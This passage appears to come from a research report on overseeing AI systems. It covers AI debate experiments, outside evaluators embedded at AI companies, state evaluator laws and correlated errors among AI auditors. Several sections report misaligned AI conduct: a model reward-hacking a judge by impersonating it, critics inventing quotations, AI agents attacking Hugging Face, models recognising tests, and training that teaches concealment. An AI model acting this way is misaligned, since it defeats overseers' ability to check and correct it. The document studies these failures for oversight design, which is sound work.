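| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

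Debate helped in the first three pairings, and the small differences in the other two could be chance. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's own checking were lost together, the experiment cannot show whether one matters more. Five pairings is also a small sample, and the gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

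When shown a solution without arguments, the Qwen and Gemini judges in the three successful pairings tended to approve too many solutions, while Opus 4.5 approved too few correct ones. Compared with consultancy, debate cut the false approval rate in these pairings by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often judges rejected correct solutions. Opposing experts, by contrast, made mock jurors more sceptical of both good and bad research. If a judge approves 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, cutting the false approval rate to 21% raises the likelihood ratio of approval from 3 to 4.3.

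The back-and-forth added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A single critique takes fewer resources than a debate, but this finding gives little support to Irving and colleagues' theory, in which a long exchange narrows the dispute to something the judge can check.

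### Human judges with nothing hidden

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few members of the public know well. About half the participants began with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

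This is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it beats consultancy. The people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. The difference in final accuracy could also be due to chance, since the percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people. After a debate, people still chose the wrong answer more than 40% of the time.

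Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues pooled people's verdicts after the debate and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting people discuss the debate in groups did not help.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% without help to 47.5%.

Human judges also respond to style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which slanted rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. However, the researchers had selected debates in which the rhetoric had already swayed at least one AI judge.

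### Training models to win debates

The models in the experiments above had not been trained against the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time.

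In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic and received more reward in that role when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer than without a critic. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy also held up as training continued, which is more useful than the higher peak because developers who lack correct answers would not know when to stop training.

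This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge found persuasive. Even with the limit, critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them anyway. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and made false accusations. In that case, letting the first debater reply helped the judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more than they did in Elasky and colleagues' experiment once critics have learned to bluff.

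Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training made the model's answers more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Debate thus reduces the risk of capture through unanswered arguments, but it can create a risk of capture by the critic.

### When the gap in ability widens

A critic has to know more than the judge to be useful, but a judge who knows far too little cannot check what the critic says. Debate may therefore work best when the gap is moderate. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied four games, including debate, in which weaker AI models tried to oversee stronger ones. It reports that for a given gap between the models, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but that success rates fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger.

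Engels and colleagues measured the gap in Elo, the rating system used in chess. They estimated that at a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player should win about 10 games in 11, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in each of the other games. These figures describe particular games between AI models, so they are a poor guide to how often people would succeed. The decline in success as the gap widens is more informative, because it suggests that a method that works on today's systems could fail on their successors.

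### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the example about prime numbers, the opponent could always tell which half contained the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that debaters often can't locate the error. According to Michael and colleagues, Barnes and Christiano had people debate tricky physics questions and noticed that a dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many small steps. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step was wrong. The judge may be unable to tell such an *obfuscated argument* from a sound argument of the same length.

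Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a serious problem in their own debates. But their debaters could settle most disputes by quoting the story, and no such text exists for many questions about an advanced system's work.

The original theory also assumed the honest debater had unrealistic computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest system can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if its opponent can use exponentially more. This guarantee applies to tasks that can be written as a computation that sometimes uses human judgments, and it treats those judgments as correct by definition.

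*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true, without having to find the error. The prover must then challenge an estimate, and the debate continues on that part.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can rate every step 99% likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge has reason to doubt the conclusion. The prover cannot reliably say which ratings are too low, because it does not know where the error is.

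The same calculation shows why the method needs an assumption about true claims. If all 100 steps are certain but the estimator again rates each at 99%, a true conclusion also looks only 37% likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that a true claim has a *stable* argument, meaning its conclusion changes little when the estimates for its parts are slightly wrong. An argument with several independent lines of support might be stable, but a long chain of essential steps might not be. The guarantee also requires the two debaters to have comparable computing power and the judge to be right about the simplest steps.

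### When the person makes mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for a person who sometimes gets a check wrong. They study one AI system, as in consultancy, and a person who tests its claim through a series of small checks. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough have passed.

Their proof assumes limits on how often a false claim can pass a check and how often the person makes a mistake. Under those limits, the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a level chosen in advance, whatever the system says. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all checks, of the chances that the system answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

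Suppose a false claim fails half of all checks, the system always answers adequately, and the person misreads one check in ten.

| Checks required | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |

A person who never made mistakes would accept every true claim, but a fallible person who adds checks to keep out false claims will also reject more true ones. Using smaller checks can help, but only if each is enough easier to get right to make up for there being more of them.

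The limits on error must hold whatever the system might say, and a persuasive system could make mistakes more likely. Zhang and colleagues leave the limits to be justified separately for each application. They ran simulations with a second AI model in place of the person, so they did not measure how often people make such mistakes.

### Equal debaters with opposed interests

Debate also needs opponents of about equal skill, because a stronger debater might tell lies that the other cannot refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model on both sides. This also gives both sides access to the same information, which few human rivals have. But the contest can still be unequal when the debaters are equally able, as it was when the critic won by writing at length. Equal debaters can also both be weak. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates their judges got wrong,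 the honest debater had failed to present important evidence.

Using the same model on both sides creates another problem, because two copies may share a blind spot. Elasky and colleagues found that their critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions, rather than by inventing objections to correct ones. If both copies endorse the same wrong solution, the judge may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

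The debaters must also have no common interest in misleading the judge. Scoring the debate so that one side's gain is the other's loss removes one reason to cooperate, but it does not control the systems' goals outside the game. Irving and colleagues also warn that a capable system might tamper with the game so that both sides win. Researchers could test for collusion by giving both debaters a shared reason to hide a known fault and checking whether either reports it.

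Finally, the disputed claim has to break down into steps the judge can check. Claims in mathematics and code often do, which is partly why researchers use them. Whether a research plan is safe may depend on many weak signs taken together, or on concepts the judge does not understand. A debate that narrows such a question to one checkable point could produce a correct verdict on that point and still leave the judge wrong about the plan.

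## Outside evaluators of AI companies

AI developers hold much of the evidence about whether their work is safe, including training records, unreleased models and the private doubts of their staff. Outside evaluators examine some of that evidence and report to everyone else. As in a company audit, the developer is the informed party and the evaluator is the judge. Listed companies must be audited, but no American law will require audits of AI developers before 2028.

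### Access on the developer's terms

An outside evaluator gets access only if a developer invites or hires it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer controls the terms in both cases. Developers have reportedly withheld details of their models and given evaluators very little time.

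When the nonprofit METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic supplied the non-public evidence through existing documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public facts METR could publish. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR says it takes no funding from leading AI developers. That removes the incentive a fee creates, but the developers still control the evidence.

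An evaluator's favourable report is much less informative if the evaluator sees only part of a developer's work. Suppose an evaluator never raises a false alarm and finds 90% of the serious problems in whatever it examines. If it examines everything, it clears every safe developer and 10% of unsafe ones, so a safe developer is 10 times as likely to be cleared as an unsafe one (a likelihood ratio of 10). If it examines a quarter of the work, and a problem is equally likely to be anywhere, it clears 77.5% of unsafe developers and the ratio falls to about 1.3. If unsafe developers know where their problems are and choose which quarter to show, the ratio could fall to 1, and approval would then be no evidence of safety.

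### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

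Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

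Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt Anthropic's models, under a partnership the two announced in December 2025. Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron created a similar conflict of interest.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published on November 5, gives the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had described in October, though a different agreement may have applied. METR listed the important evidence it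 could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

In the other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has little reason to invent a criticism, so this disagreement is stronger evidence than METR's agreement that the risk was low.

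Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "auditing", because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A clean opinion on a company's accounts is informative because the accounting rules are public. Until AI evaluators have comparable rules, Cotra argues, outsiders need to see the evidence as well as the verdict.

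### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

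*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and the company's response. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and describes them as a response to a breach of trust.

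The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. The best test would be whether OpenAI would also have dismissed someone who broke the same rule to pass on good news. To answer that, an outsider would need to see the messages and know how OpenAI had handled earlier breaches.

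The dismissals could make other employees more cautious, whatever the reason for them. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement. Boeing's authorized representatives similarly worried about reporting undue pressure.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four outside organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities there. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work.

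The other two are Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, and the nonprofit Transluce. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
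| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
| What the developer can redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

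Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

NPR reports that Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches the team. Approving specific employees may reassure staff about what they can safely say, but it also lets OpenAI choose whom the evaluators can freely question. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to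 others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If he is right, the calculation above applies, and the public would learn little about OpenAI's models in general from a favourable Apollo report.

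The most useful term in these agreements may be the evaluator's right to describe the agreement's limits. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can draw conclusions from what its report leaves out.

### The case for working inside, and the case against

Evaluators used to get only the finished model, often shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before its release, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring, which an outsider with only the model cannot see. Models may also recognise when someone is testing them.

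Embedding also puts skilled people where the evidence is. Few people can do this work, and many of them have worked at the companies or know people who work there. The argument for delegating aircraft certification to Boeing's engineers was much the same.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended.

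Such ties could lead to moral seduction, and daily contact with Anthropic's staff will probably strengthen them, though none of this proves that METR's findings are slanted. Financial independence would not remove a related concern. Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators and developers may have the same ideas about which risks matter.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison supports the critics at least as much. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away. Examiners can also become too deferential despite their legal authority. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the Columbia professor David Beim to review its supervision, and his 2009 report criticised its examiners' deference to the banks.

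### What the new laws require

Several states have passed laws on AI evaluators, and Congress is considering its own. Kalkar and colleagues summarise them as they stood in October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who approves evaluators | Who must use one |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State Government Operations Agency | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | No body specified | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 |
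| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five evaluators | Nobody |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | US Department of Commerce | Very large frontier developers, twice a year |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Mainly the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Developers of frontier models, twice a year |

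The summary lists no provision in any of these measures for assigning evaluators to developers or paying them from a common fund. Developers would therefore presumably choose and pay their own evaluators, as plants in Gujarat once did. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of the developers, but that independence cannot mean much if auditors may depend on developers' fees for their income.

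Licensing keeps out unqualified evaluators, but Gujarat's experience suggests it does little about lenient ones. Two provisions could even make leniency more attractive. In Connecticut, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit, which makes an easy pass more valuable. The Great American draft would protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, and that protection would cover an evaluator that didn't notice its judgment had drifted.

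### Designs for independence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance according to how much an audit relies on the company's own statements. It places the best current practice at the first level. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, so this assessment is partly the evaluators' own estimate of what they can do.

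To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, and call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

One partial remedy is to limit how much an evaluator can earn from a single client. Under international ethics rules for accountants, a listed client that supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two consecutive years counts as a threat to the firm's independence. An evaluator would need at least seven developers paying equal fees to stay under that limit, and few companies build frontier models. Working in other industries too could make the limit easier to meet, but evaluators might then know less about AI.

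The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions for an evaluator's work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Such documentation will help readers compare assessments, but as a form of disclosure, it relies on them to discount weak assessments enough.

Kalkar and colleagues go further and propose a common fund, with its own administrator, to separate the people who pay for evaluations from the people who do them. If a developer disputed a finding, the administrator would choose a second evaluator and pay it from a protected reserve. This resembles the scheme in Gujarat, which paid auditors centrally, but it would use a second evaluation of disputed findings instead of routine back-checks.

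Their plan also limits the developer's control of the evidence. Before testing begins, the evaluator would write down its questions, its methods and the access it needs, much as a drug company preregisters a trial. An oversight body would check that the requests were proportionate, and an arbitrator could order the developer to comply. If evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding documents.

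No legislature has adopted the whole plan. It would need a law requiring developers to pay into the fund and obey the arbitrator, and developers influence what such laws contain.

### Industry influence on the rules

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences American rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy and 10 influence over academic research. These counts reflect what the experts worry about and don't measure how often companies succeed.

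TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the AI Act. The draft that lawmakers later approved did not classify them that way. But other companies had argued for the same thing, and lawmakers put separate duties on the makers of such models, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's lobbying achieved.

Developers can also influence which risks evaluators look for. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, and Kalkar and colleagues report that under it the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that this neglects more common harms, such as those from software that screens job applicants. Their organisations are in the evaluation business and could gain work if evaluations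 covered more harms. Even without industry influence, a legislature might choose to address the largest dangers first.

Carpenter and Moss's warning against inferring capture from a disliked outcome applies here. Critics accuse large developers of capture when they support licensing, because it could shut out smaller rivals, and also when they oppose regulation. If both support and opposition count as evidence of capture, a company's position can't help show whether capture occurred. Researchers could test for it better by comparing successive drafts of a bill with each company's requests, and checking whether the text moved toward those requests when independent experts had advised against them.

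## Which safeguards carry over to AI oversight

Each safeguard in the human cases depends on a condition that AI oversight may not meet.

| Safeguard | Strength of the human evidence | What it needs | Whether AI oversight has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choice and pay of the judge | Strong. Duflo and colleagues' package of new rules cut false readings by about 80% | A qualified judge whom the informed party cannot pick or dismiss | Not yet. AI companies still choose their evaluators |
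| Back-checks | Strong as part of the same package, tentative alone | A second measurement that the informed party cannot influence | Often for code and mathematics, rarely for open-ended work |
| Tests fixed in advance | Moderate. Kaplan and Irvin found benefits in 57% of earlier heart trials and 8% of later, registered ones, partly for other reasons | A measurable outcome, and a judge who will not switch tests | Partly. Models may recognise the test |
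| Opposed advocates | Mixed. Levett and Kovera's mock jurors came to doubt good and bad research alike | Equally skilled rivals, and a judge who can weigh what they produce | Partly. Debate helped some AI judges and not others |
| Rotation | Conflicting, in the studies that Moore and colleagues reviewed | A successor with nothing to defend and different blind spots | Easy to arrange, but a new model may repeat the old one's mistakes |
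| Disclosure | Weak. Cain and colleagues' advisers exaggerated more after disclosing | A judge who knows how much to discount | Seldom |
| Training the judge | Weak. The course that Ash and colleagues studied shifted rulings without clearly improving them | Knowledge a person can acquire in time, from a neutral teacher | Less and less as systems improve |
| Whistleblowers | Moderate. Dyck and colleagues credited employees with exposing 17% of frauds, and 41% in healthcare, where rewards are available | An insider who understands the problem and can safely report it | Partly. Staff may fear dismissal or not know what a system did |

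Independent appointment and back-checks have the best evidence. A law could extend independent appointment to AI companies, and the main obstacle is political. Back-checks are harder to apply to a very capable system, because somebody must be able to repeat the measurement.

### Finding a peer

Human institutions usually check an expert by using a *peer*, someone about as skilled as the expert but with different interests. In Gujarat, engineering colleges repeated the auditors' pollution readings. FDA statisticians reanalyse drug companies' data, and a second surgeon can question the first one's advice. Rotation and opposing advocates also supply peers, and many whistleblowers recognise misconduct because they do the same work themselves. Even an independently appointed checker needs comparable skill. Paying auditors from a central fund produced honest readings in Gujarat because the audit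 firms already knew how to measure pollution.

People can still act as peers for AI systems on many tasks. When a system outperforms every human at a task, the overseer can sometimes judge the outcome instead. Statisticians can count how many patients survive without understanding how a drug works, and anyone can see whether a program passes a thorough set of tests. But this works only if the outcome is known early enough to act on. A company may discover an error in its plan for training the next AI system only after carrying out the plan. For work like that, the only available peer may be another AI system.

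### AI auditors that make the same mistakes

An AI auditor as skilled as the system it checks can still miss the faults that the system itself misses. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading every audit on who controls the auditor, which AI components it shares with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

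Their model shows how shared components weaken an audit. Suppose the system and the auditor each miss a share *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means the misses are independent and 1 means they always coincide. If the system has missed a fault, the chance that the auditor misses it too is

*p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*).

If a system and its auditor each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, the auditor catches 90% of the faults that got past the system. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor catches 45% of those faults, and at a correlation of 1 it catches none.

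Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far AI judges share errors when they choose the better of two answers. On one set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The votes of *n* such judges carry as much independent evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

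independent judges, so these three count as about 1.4. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the total above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. In the auditing example, a correlation of 0.56 would mean that the auditor caught only about 40% of the faults the system had missed. Auditing is a different task from comparing answers, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate what happens when a company's internal team audits an AI agent with a second agent from the same model family. The team would catch and report 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, and none of those that an operator could hide by rewriting the logs. The 5.9% comes from assumed values, not a real audit. They assume that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, so it catches 9.9% of the faults the first missed. They also assume that the team reports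 60% of what the second agent catches. Other values they consider give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

Under the same assumptions, an outside firm that used the company's model family would report 8.9% of these faults. An internal team with unrelated models, mechanical checks and tamper-evident records would report at least 51.6%. If the assumptions are roughly right, a company gains little by hiring an outside firm that relies on the company's models.

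Buying the auditor from a different developer may not help much either. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between three Gemini models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that errors matched more closely between a large Qwen model and a large Gemma model, which come from different developers, than between two Qwen models of different sizes (0.78 against 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match). Both large models got 124 claims wrong, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of these.

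Hard questions may explain part of the overlap in AI panels' errors, because people who work separately also make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. But AI panels appear to share errors more than human panels do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older AI models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

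Weaker models make mistakes that are more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel's effective size rose from 1.9 judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models were less accurate, and the mixed panel beat those three by 71.3% to 68.0%. The independence of weak judges therefore helps most where the strong judges are unreliable.

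Ordinary software shares none of a model's blind spots, but it checks only what its programmers thought to check. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored web pages and found changes on 298 of them. The length stayed the same on 294 of those pages, so a tool that compared only lengths would have missed almost every change.

An auditor that has the same goals as the system it audits would make a poor peer reviewer, even if its errors were independent. Two copies of one model presumably share whatever goals training gave them. Overseers can estimate how often models make the same errors by testing them on questions with known answers, but they have no comparable test for shared goals.

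### What an overseer can do to an AI but not to a person

An overseer can copy an AI system, rerun it on altered material and question copies that have no memory of one another's answers. This allows a direct test for capture that is rarely possible with a human judge. Murrie and colleagues could not tell which of their forensic experts were biased, because each worked for only one side. An overseer could give an AI auditor the same file twice, naming the developer as its client the first time and the developer's rival the second. If repeated runs give consistently different reports, the auditor leans toward its client, and the overseer can discover this without understanding the file.

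The test finds only the biases that an overseer thinks to look for, and an auditor that makes the same mistake for every client would pass. An agent that has spent days working on live systems is also hard to rerun, because nobody can restore everything it changed.

Overseers can also look inside an AI system. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, points out that people often cannot accurately report what influenced their decisions, and that nobody can inspect their minds to find out. Methods for inspecting AI models are still limited, and they do not solve the problem of shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models judged the same claims. They wrongly agreed on 13.3% of the false claims in their written answers, and on 9.1% when their judgments were read from their internal activity instead. The internal readings were more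 accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated (0.28, against 0.25 for the written answers).

Finally, developers can retrain a system that performs badly. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of motivating people, such as incentives and penalties, will work on AI agents, whereas retraining changes the system directly. However, retraining can also teach a system concealment, as Google's penalty on written reasoning did.

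### Tests a model can recognise and records nobody can read

The gap in ability between a company's managers and its auditors stays much the same from year to year, but each new AI model may widen the gap between AI and its overseers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's warning that today's safeguards may fail once AI systems can understand and plan around them.

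An AI system that recognises tests could weaken surprise checks. Gujarat's auditors could not tell which 20% of their readings would face a back-check. If an AI system could recognise four out of five such checks and behave well during those, the real rate of surprise checks would fall from 20% to 4%. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped to debug the tools that developers used to evaluate them. The equivalent in Gujarat would have been letting the plants repair the colleges' instruments.

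Speed and volume can overwhelm even an overseer who could understand every line. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the team gave much of the reading to AI, used about $400,000 worth of computing, and still doubted whether its AI had reported truthfully. OpenAI's own engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that outside testers are also struggling with the cost of computing.

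Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish systems that people cannot understand from systems that people build faster than anyone can check. They regard building faster than anyone can check as a choice, and want companies to publish how long they spend on building and on checking. These figures would not measure the quality of the checks, but a shrinking share of time spent on checking would be an early warning that outsiders could understand without technical knowledge.

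Overseers have relied heavily on models' written reasoning to cope with the volume, and that reasoning is becoming less revealing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

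### Reviewing procedure and reasons

For over a century, courts have judged experts whose work they could not follow. Caputo traces the American practice to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads. Judges could not tell whether the commission's rates were sensible. In a 1913 case, the Supreme Court decided that judges could instead ask whether the commission had enough evidence on record and had followed fair procedures. By 1983 courts also expected an agency to consider the important aspects of a problem, address reasonable alternatives and explain its changes of policy. They still left most of the science to the agency. "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly admitted during the deliberations over a 1984 air pollution case.

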